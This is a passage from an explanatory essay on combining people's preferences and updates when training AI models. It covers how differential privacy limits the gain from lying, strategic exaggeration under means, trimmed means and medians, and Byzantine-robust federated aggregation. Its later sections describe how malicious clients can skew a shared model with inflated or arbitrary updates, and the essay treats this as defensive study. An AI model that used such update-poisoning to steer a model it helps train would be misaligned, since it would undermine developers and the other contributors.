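VaultGemma's privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A 5,000-token essay fills at least five sequences, and the training data could include up to seven copies of it, each counted separately. By the group rule, the essay's author could have an ε of 70. Units can also differ within a single paper, so its ε values aren't always comparable. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) protects each user in an experiment on emails and each example in an experiment on mathematical web pages.

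### Private reward models

A developer who trains on preferences can add noise when fitting the reward model, when training the assistant, or both. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* adds it only when fitting the reward model and then never uses the raters' comparisons again. Further calculation on a private result can't raise ε unless it uses the original data again. Training the assistant therefore can't raise a rater's ε, even though it can turn small differences in score into large differences in behaviour.

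A reward model is also easier to clip. The method freezes a 2-billion-parameter language model and trains only a final layer, so a comparison's gradient can't be longer than the difference between the two responses' features. If the developer sets C to the largest possible difference, clipping never changes a gradient. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on comparisons without a reward model. Its gradients can grow without limit as the assistant's probability of giving a response approaches zero, so clipping distorts them more.

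With 32,000 comparisons, the private reward model picked the preferred response in 58.9% of test pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Private DPO scored about 52%, but these results are only roughly comparable because the DPO model has no reward score, so the test used its response probabilities instead. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons and cautious optimisation, private DPO made the model worse than before training, while the private reward model achieved 57% of the possible improvement. But private DPO did better in a simulation with 100 comparisons and more aggressive optimisation.

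Accuracy hardly rose between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2, which suggests that the frozen features, rather than the noise, limited the reward model's accuracy. If so, a developer could use a smaller ε. The paper's theory supports this. With n comparisons, ordinary error shrinks as 1/n and the error from privacy as 1/(nε)², so the privacy error becomes the smaller of the two once n exceeds about 1/ε². Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 comparisons at ε = 0.01. A rater with ten comparisons would then have a total ε of 0.1 and could gain at most 0.05 by lying. This theory covers only a final layer on fixed features, and nobody has shown that it works for a whole language model.

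Such simple reward models may still be good enough. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), which creates artificial preference data under a privacy guarantee, a linear reward model was competitive with a fully trained GPT-2. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* takes a different approach that scales to larger assistants. It changes the training objective instead of each gradient and reports results for models with up to 32 billion parameters at ε = 0.5. These models won more than 70% of comparisons against a private supervised baseline.

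### What a reported ε says about lying

The formula from the previous section, γ ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), converts each reported ε into a limit on the gain from misreporting one unit.

| Work | Unit | Reported ε | Limit on gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* | one verdict | 0.1 to 2 | 0.05 to 0.76 |
| *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* | one comparison | 0.5 | 0.24 |
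| *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* | one comparison | 0.5 to 2 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| *VaultGemma* | one sequence | 2 | 0.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues' AUP-RLHF | one rater | 3 to 8 | 0.91 to over 0.99 |
| Zhao and colleagues | one prompt | 8 | over 0.99 |

Some of these limits are too low. VaultGemma's ε, like Zhao and colleagues', covers adding or removing an entry. A misreport replaces an entry, which amounts to removing one and adding another, so the limit should be calculated with 2ε, and VaultGemma's rises to 0.96. The only work in the table that protects a whole rater has an ε too large to limit the incentive to misreport by much. The model trained with the lowest ε, 0.1, scored 0.530 in its evaluation, against 0.704 for a method without privacy.

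These values can still help protect privacy. At ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags one in a thousand sequences that were not in the training data can correctly flag at most 0.74% of those that were. At ε = 8, an attacker who wrongly flags one in 100,000 can correctly flag at most about 3%. VaultGemma's developers also gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. It never did, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some.

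A liar can benefit without that kind of certainty. At ε = 2, the guarantee allows a lie to raise the chance of a favourable outcome from 12% to 88%, and the difference is the limit of 0.76. The guarantee protects better against someone who wants a very unlikely outcome. A one-in-a-million chance can rise only to about 7 in a million at ε = 2, or 0.3% at ε = 8.

### Why the real gain may be much smaller

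A reported ε and δ describe only one point on a curve. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the same training run satisfies the definition for every ε from 0 upwards, with a larger δ for each smaller ε. Developers usually report a point with a tiny δ because privacy has to cover rare but serious leaks. The gain from lying depends on the other end of the curve, where ε is small. At ε = 0, the gain formula that includes δ reduces to δ itself, which can be a much lower limit than the reported point gives.

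In Zhao and colleagues' maths runs, each prompt had a 1.8% chance of joining each of the 50 rounds, so there was a 40% chance that training never used it. A false prompt produces no gain if training never uses it, so the average gain can't exceed 0.60, even though ε = 8 on its own allows over 0.99.

VaultGemma's settings give a lower limit still. Its 13 trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so a sequence had a probability q of about 1 in 24,500 of joining any one of the T = 100,000 batches. If each batch is an independent random sample, including a sequence instead of leaving it out can change the probability of any outcome by at most

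½ · √[(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1))^T − 1].

With VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614, this comes to about 0.023. Replacing a sequence can have twice that effect, so a person who misreports one sequence gains at most about 0.05, compared with the limit of 0.96 that follows from ε alone. The limit grows with each extra sequence the person controls, and at 22 sequences this calculation no longer gives a useful limit.

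Even the lower figure assumes that the liar's gradient has the maximum length and the most effective direction every time training uses it. It also assumes that the liar cares about exactly the outcomes the lie makes more likely. Real contributors seldom know enough about other people's reports to come close to this worst case. A developer who wants to make a claim about incentives should therefore calculate δ at ε = 0, treating everything one contributor submitted as a single unit.

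## Averages, trimmed means and medians when people exaggerate

Clipping limits the size of each contribution, but contributors lose nothing by going up to the limit. A survey with a fixed scale has the same weakness. In the caution example, seventy people want 0.2 and thirty want 0.9, so the honest mean is 0.41. Nobody can move the mean by more than 0.01, yet everyone has a reason to report one end of the scale.

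### When exaggeration costs nothing

If one of the seventy reports 0, the mean falls by only 0.002, and if one of the thirty reports 1, it rises by 0.001. If all 100 people exaggerate this way, the seventy lower the mean by 0.14 and the thirty raise it by 0.03, so it is 0.30 instead of 0.41.

To exaggerate effectively, a person only needs to know whether the result will be above or below their ideal. If thirty people report 0.9 and the other seventy all report 0, the mean is still 0.27, so each of the seventy can safely report 0 whatever the others in that group report.

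Adding people reduces each person's influence but not the distortion when everyone exaggerates. Among 10,000 people with the same split of opinion, nobody can gain more than 0.00002 by exaggerating alone, but the result is still 0.30 if everyone does. Because γ covers only one person's lie, it doesn't limit how far the result moves when thousands of people exaggerate.

A slight dislike of lying could outweigh such a tiny gain, and so could having to spend credits to express a stronger preference, as in quadratic voting. But on an ordinary rating form, dragging a slider to 0 is as easy as dragging it to 0.2.

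The developer could narrow the scale. If the form accepts only levels from 0.1 to 0.9, exaggeration gives 0.34, which is closer to the honest mean. But people who want 0 can't report it, and the developer has ruled out results below 0.1 or above 0.9 even if everybody wants them.

Exaggeration also hides how far apart people's opinions are. If the thirty wanted 0.5 instead of 0.9, the honest mean would fall from 0.41 to 0.29. The exaggerated mean would stay at 0.30, because the thirty would still report 1. Once everybody reports 0 or 1, the mean depends only on how many people are on each side.

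When the level falls from 0.41 to 0.30, each of the seventy people in the majority gains 0.11 in utility and each of the thirty in the minority loses 0.11, so average utility rises.

### What a minority gets from an average

Even after that loss, the thirty do better than they would under majority rule, which on a single scale gives the median, 0.20. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out when this happens. They assume single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has one ideal level and likes a result less the further it is from that level in either direction. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports where no one can gain by changing only their own.

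In equilibrium, everyone whose ideal is above the result reports 1, and everyone whose ideal is below it reports 0. Only people whose ideal equals the result may report something in between. Renault and Trannoy prove that exactly one result is possible. With n people of equal weight and ideals b₁ to bₙ, it is

y = median(b₁, …, bₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n−1)/n).

For the caution level, the list contains the 100 ideals and the 99 numbers from 0.01 to 0.99. Ninety of the 199 entries are at or below 0.20, and the next ten are 0.21 to 0.30, so the median is 0.30. In a large group, the formula simplifies to finding the level y at which the share of people who want more than y equals y. Here y is 0.30 because 30% of people want more than that.

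Renault and Trannoy say that averaging protects a minority if it moves the result from the overall median towards the minority's own median, without going past it. This always happens if the minority's share of the votes lies between those two medians. The thirty meet this condition, because 0.3 lies between 0.2 and 0.9.

If 85 people want 0.2 and fifteen want 0.9, the mean of honest reports is 0.305. When people exaggerate, the equilibrium result is 0.2, the same as under majority rule, because the 85 can report low enough to get exactly what they want even if all fifteen report 1. Renault and Trannoy show that a minimum report can help the minority in such cases. If nobody may report less than 0.1, the 85 report 0.1, the fifteen report 1, and the result is 0.235. Under majority rule, a minimum report would change the result only if it were above 0.2, which would rule out the majority's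 ideal.

How well a minority is protected also depends on which side of the majority it is on. With equal weights, the equilibrium result lies between the overall median and the middle of the scale. So if seventy people want 0.2 and thirty want 0, the result is 0.2. Honest reports would give a mean of 0.14, but the seventy have far more room than they need to exaggerate upwards, while the thirty are already at the end of the scale and cannot report anything lower.

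For the same reason, a minority with a moderate view can have too much influence. Suppose sixty people want 0 and forty want 0.3. The honest mean is 0.12 and the median is 0. Under strategic averaging the forty get exactly 0.3, because the sixty cannot exaggerate by reporting less than 0. This is further from the honest mean than the median is.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, calculate how large this distortion can be. Suppose a large group reaches an equilibrium result of y. A share y of its members have ideals of at least y, so the honest mean is at least y². The rest have ideals of at most y, so the honest mean is at most y + (1 − y)y. A group with an honest mean of m must therefore reach a result between 1 − √(1 − m) and √m. The gap is widest at m = 0.5, where the result can range from 0.29 to 0.71, up to 0.21 away from the honest mean.

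If the honest mean is 0.41, averaging exaggerated reports gives a result between 0.23 and 0.64, while the median can be anywhere from 0 to 0.82. Averaging has the narrower range whenever the honest mean is between 0.25 and 0.75. A developer who expects opinion to be divided, but doesn't know how, therefore runs less risk of an extreme result by using an average, even if everyone exaggerates.

The theory doesn't require people to know each other's preferences. Renault and Trannoy report that, in large groups, the result approaches the same level whether or not they do. Firms behave similarly under a French tax that lets them choose which schools and training programmes receive their money. The money a school receives depends on a weighted average of the firms' choices, and firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to a single institution.

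### Trimming the extremes

A trimmed mean discards the most extreme reports before averaging, but exaggeration can still move it more than it moves a plain mean. Suppose the developer drops the ten lowest and ten highest of the 100 reports. If everyone is honest, sixty reports of 0.2 and twenty of 0.9 remain, and their mean is 0.375. If everyone exaggerates, sixty reports of 0 and twenty of 1 remain, and their mean is 0.25. Exaggeration therefore moves the trimmed mean by 0.125, compared with 0.11 for the plain mean.

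In this example, trimming removes the gain from lying alone. If one of the seventy reports 0 and everyone else is honest, the developer discards the false report and the result stays at 0.375. It stays there until more than ten people lie. The eleventh lowers the result by 0.0025, and if all seventy report 0 while the thirty stay honest, it falls to 0.225. Reporting 0 can't hurt any of the seventy and may help them.

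When opinions are more varied, even one person can gain. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) gives an example with ideals of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. If everyone reports honestly, dropping the highest and lowest reports leaves a mean of 0.35. If the person who wants 0.25 reports 0 instead, the rule drops that 0 but brings the 0.05 back into the average, and the result falls to about 0.28.

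Louis and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. Ordinary Nash equilibrium predicts very little here. For example, everyone reporting 0.7 is an equilibrium whatever people want, because no single person can change the result. So they use strong equilibrium, in which no group can benefit all its members by changing their reports together. For any odd number of people and any amount of trimming short of the median, a strong equilibrium exists, and every strong equilibrium gives the same result. Everyone whose ideal is below that result reports 0, and everyone whose ideal is above it reports 1, just as they do without trimming.

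The result is again the median of people's ideals and n − 1 fixed numbers. If the rule drops k reports from each end, the fixed numbers are (j − k)/(n − 2k) for j from 1 to n − 1, with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. More trimming moves these numbers from the middle of the scale to its ends, where they cancel out, so the median depends more on people's ideals. Louis and colleagues prove that extra trimming never moves the result closer to the middle of the scale or further from the median ideal.

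In the caution example, the strategic result falls from 0.30 without trimming to 0.25 with a 10% trim, and dropping 17 reports from each end lowers it to 0.20. The thirty then get no more than they would under majority rule. If everyone were honest, the developer would have to drop thirty reports from each end before the thirty people lost all their influence.

So trimming is a poor remedy for exaggeration on a bounded scale. Louis and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants a moderate result may do best not to trim at all. Trimming doesn't tighten the influence cap either. One report can move the plain mean by at most 0.01, but it can move the trimmed mean by up to 1/80, or 0.0125, because the developer averages only the eighty reports left after trimming.

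Trimming helps much more when the form accepts any number. The person who could lower the plain mean to 0.2 by entering −20.8 would achieve nothing with trimming, because the developer would discard the entry.

### The median and imaginary voters

Trimming until only the middle report, the median, is left removes the reason to exaggerate. Suppose the median is above your ideal. Your honest report is already below the median, so lowering it changes nothing. Raising it changes nothing unless it passes the median, and then it can only move the result further from your ideal. The same argument works in reverse if the median is below your ideal, and if the median is your ideal, you have nothing to gain. The median is therefore strategyproof whenever preferences are single-peaked, a result economists credit to a 1980 paper by Hervé Moulin.

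The median achieves this because it doesn't depend on how far away the other reports are. The caution level is 0.2 whether the thirty want 0.3, 0.9 or 1. Renault and Trannoy show that the mean is the only rule that matches the group's opinion when everyone agrees, gives everyone equal weight and stays the same when two people change their minds by equal amounts in opposite directions. The median fails the last condition. If two people who want 0.2 and 0.9 both move to 0.55, the median of a closely divided group could change, although the mean would stay the same.

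The median doesn't make honesty strictly better than every alternative, because most people could report many other levels without changing the median. It also caps influence poorly. When opinion splits almost evenly between the two ends of the scale, one person can move the median from one end to the other.

Moulin's theorem offers a way around some of these problems. As Renault and Trannoy state it, a rule that looks only at people's ideals is strategyproof, efficient and equal in its treatment of everyone exactly when it takes the median of the n ideals and n − 1 fixed numbers. Economists call the fixed numbers phantom voters. They are imaginary reports that the designer chooses in advance. (Chen and colleagues' private median also uses imaginary reports, but draws their number at random.)

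The formula for strategic averaging is a rule of this kind. A developer could therefore ask 100 people for their ideals, add 99 imaginary reports at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and take the median. The result would be 0.30, the same as when everyone exaggerates under the mean, but nobody could gain by lying. The imaginary reports are spaced 0.01 apart, so no real person could move the result by more than 0.01.

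| Rule for 100 reports | Result if honest | Result if strategic | Most one person can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Mean after dropping ten from each end | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Median with 99 evenly spaced imaginary reports | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

For a single bounded number, the median with evenly spaced imaginary reports looks like the best of these rules. Like the mean, it caps each person's influence, and like the median, it gives no one a reason to misreport. It also gives the thirty some weight. But it can't recover the honest mean of 0.41, and it produces the same results as strategic averaging in the other cases, including the one in which forty people who want 0.3 beat sixty who want 0.

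### How much people exaggerate in experiments

Laboratory experiments confirm that many people exaggerate when reports are averaged, though fewer than the theory predicts. In De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, 168 students in Milan voted 25 times in groups of 21. Each had an assigned position from 0 to 20, voted for a number in that range, and earned more the closer the average vote came to their position. Half of them knew that each position belonged to exactly one member of their group.

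In that half, 44.4% of votes were at the end of the scale on the voter's own side, only 8.9% were honest, and just under half were neither. These figures leave out people at 0, 10 and 20, for whom the honest and strategic votes were the same. 35% of participants never voted honestly. People near the middle of the scale voted at the end 23% of the time, compared with 58% for those furthest from the middle. The other half of the students, who had less information about the group, voted in much the same way.

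If 44.4% of each side exaggerated fully in the caution example and everyone else was honest, the mean would be about 0.36, nearly halfway from 0.41 to 0.30. This is a rough guide, because many of the other votes in the experiment may have been milder exaggerations or mistakes.

Louis and colleagues compared three rules in an experiment with 135 students in Cyprus. Groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100 by taking the mean of their votes, the mean without the highest and lowest votes, or the median. Each student used one rule, for about eighty rounds. The students could see everyone's ideal number and watch the votes change in real time.

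| | Mean | Highest and lowest dropped | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a vote from the voter's ideal | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| The same, for the person with the middle ideal | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Average distance of the result from the middle ideal | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Average distance of the result from the middle of the scale | 15.6 | 20.3 | 31.1 |

Dropping the highest and lowest votes barely changed how far people exaggerated overall, and the small difference could be due to chance. People at the extremes did exaggerate a little less, as one might expect, since the rule is likely to discard their vote. But the results moved away from the middle of the scale, as the theory predicts. Under the median, the person who determined the result voted almost honestly. People with the most extreme ideals still voted about 19 points away from those ideals, probably because their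 exact vote made no difference.

Some honesty remained under the first two rules. A mixture with 77% of the weight on the strong equilibrium and 23% on the honest result best explained the outcomes. The researchers mostly chose sets of ideals for which the three rules should give different results, so the differences would probably be smaller in a typical group.

An earlier experiment is harder to interpret because other researchers describe its result differently. *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) tested whether participants would reveal the preferences the experiment gave them when the average of their votes set the quantity of a public good. Renault and Trannoy report that there was no strong misrepresentation and that the result fell somewhere between the honest and strategic ones. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation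 Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) cites the experiment as evidence of extreme voting. These descriptions could both be accurate if some participants exaggerated and others didn't.

These experiments may overstate how much raters of a shared model would exaggerate. The students were paid according to the result, voted repeatedly and had little else to think about. Each also had far more influence than one rater among 10,000. Still, people in the Milan experiment exaggerated even though someone at position 5 who voted 0 lowered the average by only 0.24 on a scale of 20.

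Complexity may limit exaggeration more than small stakes do. Puppe and Rollmann asked groups of five to divide a budget among three projects. Under the mean, people voted for extremes when the best strategy was easy to see, but less often when it wasn't. Puppe and Rollmann also tested a rule that takes the median for each project and rescales the amounts to fit the budget. This rule isn't strategyproof because of the rescaling. In two of the four sets of preferences they tested, one person could get exactly what they wanted by lying if everyone else was honest, but no participant managed to.

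## Robust aggregation of model updates and sparse scores

The caution level is a single number, but training a model means combining long lists of numbers, with one entry per weight. In federated learning, each client (such as a phone, hospital or company) uses its own data to compute a change to each weight in the shared model, and sends the list of changes, called an update, to a server. The server usually averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round. Since averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, a single client can send one large enough to move the model wherever it chooses.

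Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send the server anything in place of an honest update. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The server doesn't know which clients are Byzantine. Robust aggregation replaces the average of the updates with a rule whose result a limited number of Byzantine clients can't move far.

### Four robust rules

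Suppose seven clients each send an update with two numbers. Five honest clients send (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2), which have a mean of (2, 2). Two Byzantine clients both send (100, −100), which moves the mean of all seven updates to about (30, −27).

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean takes a separate trimmed mean for each position in the list, dropping as many values from each end as the number of Byzantine clients it is meant to tolerate. Dropping two from each end leaves 2, 2 and 3 in the first position and 1, 2 and 2 in the second, so the result is about (2.33, 1.67). The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each position, which gives (2, 2).

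The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. In effect, each client pulls the result towards its own update with the same force, however far away that update is, so the two Byzantine clients would pull no harder from a million than they do from a hundred. Here the geometric median is about (2.3, 1.7).

For each update the clients sent, Krum adds up the distances to the other updates, ignoring the furthest ones. It then chooses the update with the smallest total. If it ignores the two furthest, it chooses (2, 2), which has a total distance of 4, compared with 5.8 for each of the other honest updates.

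### How far Byzantine clients can move the result

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a form of guarantee that covers all four rules. Let D² be the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean. A rule has robustness constant κ if the squared distance between its result and the honest mean is at most κD², whatever the Byzantine clients send. The table gives the proved constants for 100 clients and a server that knows how many are Byzantine.

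| Byzantine clients | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise or geometric median | Krum | Lowest κ possible for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 36 | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| 49 | 3,749 | 2,601 | 153 | 24.5 |

The error also depends on how much the honest clients disagree. If they all send the same update, D is 0 and the Byzantine clients have no effect. But suppose 63 honest people want a caution level of 0.2, 27 want 0.9, and ten Byzantine clients join them. The trimmed mean's guarantee allows an error of 0.29, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual error is at most about 0.06, which occurs when all ten report 0 and the result is 0.35 instead of the honest mean of 0.41.

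No rule has a useful guarantee once half the clients are Byzantine. If fifty clients send 0 and fifty send 1,000, either half could be the honest one. The clients within each half agree, so D is 0 whichever half is honest, and the guarantee would require the result to be both 0 and 1,000.

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* that even the best possible learning rates in this setting include an error that depends on the Byzantine share and doesn't shrink as more clients join if that share stays the same.

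These guarantees also don't cap one client's influence when honest clients are divided. Like the ordinary median, both of these medians and Krum can jump from 0.2 to 0.9 when clients are split almost evenly between those values and one switches sides.

### Guessing the number of Byzantine clients

The trimmed mean and Krum both take as input the number of Byzantine clients to tolerate, which the server's operator usually has to guess. If the guess is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the server drops the ten highest and ten lowest of 100 values and averages the rest, but eleven clients each send a million. One of those values survives and makes the average of the remaining 80 about 12,500 too high, and a larger false value would increase the error further.

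Guessing too high makes the rule ignore honest clients. In the caution example, a server that prepares for thirty Byzantine clients must allow for the possibility that the seventy people who want 0.2 are the only honest ones. They agree perfectly, so the guarantee forces the result to be exactly 0.2. If all 100 people were in fact honest, the result misses their mean by 0.21. (A later section covers what honest minorities lose in this way.)

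Chen and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If f of n clients are Byzantine, a rule that can tolerate m ≥ f Byzantine clients has a κ of at least m/(n − f − m). With 100 clients, five of them Byzantine, the minimum κ is 0.06 for a rule that can tolerate five and 0.73 for one that can tolerate forty.

They also show that a rule can come within a constant factor of this minimum. The server first replaces each update with the average of itself and its nearest neighbours, then applies Krum. The averaging helps most when few clients are Byzantine. With one Byzantine client among 100, it cuts the proven κ for Krum from about 6.1 to 0.57. Without averaging, Krum can be inaccurate even if everyone is honest, because Krum outputs one client's update and discards the rest.

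### Robustness and truthfulness

Robustness guarantees assume that most clients are honest, but a truthful rule has to work even if every client is self-interested. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the incentives that rules create as a separate problem from robust aggregation.

People gain by exaggerating when the server averages their updates, and they can also gain under a robust rule such as Krum by pretending to be moderate. Suppose four clients report caution levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and a fifth wants 1. The server uses Krum, which here scores each update after ignoring the two furthest from it. If the fifth client is honest, Krum picks 0.1. If that client instead reports 0.2, matching another client's report, Krum picks 0.2, which is closer to what the fifth client wants.

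The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof under two conditions. First, people can report, and the rule can choose, any combination of values. Second, people's preferences are single-peaked across dimensions, meaning that moving one coordinate towards a person's ideal while the others stay fixed never makes that person worse off. The argument for a single median then applies to each coordinate separately. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) states that, in two dimensions, coordinate-wise medians, including versions that add imaginary reports, are the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone equally and never jump in response to a tiny change in a report.

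The condition on preferences fails when people care about how the coordinates relate to each other. Suppose three people set an assistant's caution level and how much it explains its refusals. Two of them report (0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.8), and the third wants (0.5, 0.5) but mainly cares that the two numbers match. If the third person reports honestly, the result is (0.3, 0.5). If they instead report 0.3 for explanations, the result is (0.3, 0.3), which they prefer.

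The weights of a neural network almost certainly violate this condition. People care about the assistant's behaviour, which depends on many weights at once, so moving one weight towards its value in someone's ideal model could make the assistant worse for them. Training also takes many rounds, and a client may accept a worse result in one round to influence the next. So the theorem supports using coordinate-wise medians for a few independent settings, but it doesn't show that median-based training is truthful.

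The coordinate-wise median can also produce a result that isn't a weighted average of the reports. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, it gives every project nothing. The geometric median is always a weighted average of the reports, and in this case it gives each project a third of the budget.

### When lying pays under the geometric median

No minority of colluding voters can move the geometric median arbitrarily far. When reports lie on a line, it is the ordinary median, which is strategyproof, but in two or more dimensions it is not. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three voters, one of them extremely far to the right. Each voter pulls the result toward their report with equal force, and the three pulls balance only when they point 120° apart. The far voter always pulls to the right, which also fixes the direction of the second voter's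 pull, so the third voter can only move the result along a straight line. If the third voter reports honestly, that line makes a 60° angle with the direction from the result to their ideal. The point on the line closest to the ideal is therefore at sin 60°, or about 87%, of the honest distance. By misreporting, the third voter can bring the result close to that point and reduce its distance from their ideal by a factor of nearly 1.15.

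The factor can be much larger when the other voters lie almost on a line. Suppose they disagree strongly about caution but hardly at all about formality. Near the median, a small change in caution is barely opposed, because voters on both sides keep pulling in almost the same directions as before. A small change in formality, however, turns every voter's pull against it. The results one voter can reach therefore form an ellipse much longer in caution than in formality.

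When a voter honestly pulls straight towards their ideal, the ellipse's shape diverts the result away from the reachable point closest to that ideal. The voter can bring the result closer by exaggerating their view on caution and playing down their view on formality. If the others resist changes in formality Λ times as strongly as changes in caution, honesty can leave the result up to (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) times as far from the voter's ideal as the best lie would. That factor is 1.25 for Λ = 4 and about 5 for Λ = 100. Since Λ can be arbitrarily large, El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that the factor has no upper bound.

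They also prove a more favourable result for large groups. The result assumes that the others' reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, with a finite average distance from the origin. As the number of voters grows, the factor is very likely to stay below a limit that depends only on how unevenly the group resists movement in different directions. If resistance is equal in all directions, the limit is 1 and lying gains nothing. In a simulation with 500,000 voters, the gain available to someone with 1% of the voting power grew as the distribution became more lopsided.

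A large factor doesn't necessarily mean a large gain. Suppose a person's utility falls by the distance between the result and their ideal. If a lie cuts that distance from 0.001 to 0.0002, the factor is five, but the gain γ is only 0.0008. In a big group, one voter usually can't move the result much further than that. The largest factors also require the liar's ideal to be in a very particular place.

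Still, many people could respond to the same incentive. Those who exaggerate on caution and stay quiet about formality make the reports more lopsided, which gives everyone more reason to do the same. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that people may end up ignoring every dimension except the most polarised one. The incentive is stronger if people care most about that dimension. In the example with Λ = 100, if a voter gives caution ten times the weight of formality, the factor rises from about 5 to about 50.

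The designer could reduce the incentive to misreport by rescaling the dimensions before taking the geometric median, so that voters pull less on polarised ones. With the right scaling, honesty becomes the best strategy in large groups for voters who share the same priorities. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues haven't proved that a suitable scaling always exists, and they have no general method for finding one.

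### Clients who inflate their updates

Under ordinary averaging, a client that only wants a model suited to its own data can gain by sending a larger update. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients and a model that has one weight, x. The clients' losses are, in order, x², (x − 1)² + 1, 3(x − 2)² + 2 and (x − 0.5)² + 3. Honest training settles at x = 1.25. If the first client triples its gradients, training settles at about 0.94. The first client's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, but the third client's rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

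Chakarov and colleagues then tested such scaling on three tasks: recognising handwritten characters (the FeMNIST dataset, 3,597 users), judging the sentiment of tweets (2,153 users), and predicting the next character in Shakespeare (800 users). For each task, they grouped the users' datasets into three clients. One client multiplied its gradients by a fixed factor while the other two were honest. Scaling up helped the dishonest client on FeMNIST and Shakespeare, but only marginally on the tweets.

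The effects were smaller when the server used a coordinate-wise median, as one would expect. With three clients, an inflated value can't move the median past the nearer of the two honest values. But each client supplied a third of the updates, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much one rater among thousands could gain.

Their remedy is to charge clients for long updates. At each step, a client pays C times the difference between its squared update length and the average squared length of the others. If three clients send updates of lengths 3, 1 and 1, the first pays 8C and the others receive 4C each. In the experiments, large enough payments removed the gain from scaling up updates. But an honest client whose data differ from everyone else's may also send long updates, so it could be charged too.

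*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies training without a server, in which each participant exchanges model weights with its neighbours. When *N* participants estimate an average, one who multiplies its gradients by a factor *a* eventually reduces the distance between its estimate and its preferred value to *N*/(*a* + *N* − 1) of what it would be with unaltered gradients. Halving that distance takes a factor of 6 with five participants and a factor of 101 with 100 participants. Without clipping, nothing in the averaging prevents a participant from using a factor that large.

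In Chen and Wang's payment scheme, neighbours compare how abruptly their weights change from step to step, and the one with the larger change pays the other. Chen and Wang prove that the total gain from manipulation stays finite however long training lasts, while the limit on this gain in Chakarov and colleagues' scheme can grow with the number of steps. They tested their scheme on FeMNIST and Shakespeare with five participants in a ring, two of them dishonest. Without payments, the two gained from manipulation and made the models less accurate. Payments reduced this damage, and honesty became the best choice when the payments were high enough.

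Payments don't stop someone who wants to wreck the model and doesn't mind losing money. Chen and Wang note that a malicious participant could even earn money by sending very small gradients. Competitors are an intermediate case, because they want a good model for themselves and bad ones for their rivals. Dorner and colleagues show that such firms may add so much noise to their updates that collaboration becomes useless. For a simple averaging task, they propose a remedy that requires no money, in which the server sends less accurate results to firms that appear to be cheating.

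### When only a few people rate each item

All these rules need enough honest reports to outweigh the false ones, and feedback is often too sparse for that. A platform may ask people to score millions of videos or chatbot answers, and most items get only a few scores or none. If only one person scores an item, that score is both its mean and its median. The CoVal project had this problem with criteria that only their author had rated.

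Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, cap each voter's effect directly. They call a voting rule L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most L, so F malicious voters can shift a score by at most F × L, even if nobody else has rated the item. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition for any L.

Their quadratically regularised median does. For scores θ₁ to θₙ, it chooses the z that minimises

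z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + … + |z − θₙ|.

Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the result towards 0 with a force of z/L. Each voter pulls towards their own score with a force of 1, as in the geometric median. If the result lies strictly between scores, the forces balance when

z/L = (number of scores above z) − (number of scores below z).

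With L = 0.1, if one person gives a score of 10, then z/0.1 = 1 and the result is 0.1. A score of a million would give the same result. If five people give a score of 1, then z/0.1 = 5 and the result is 0.5. Ten people giving that score are just enough to bring the result to 1. With twenty, the formula would give 2, but all twenty pull the result back once it passes 1, so it stops at 1.

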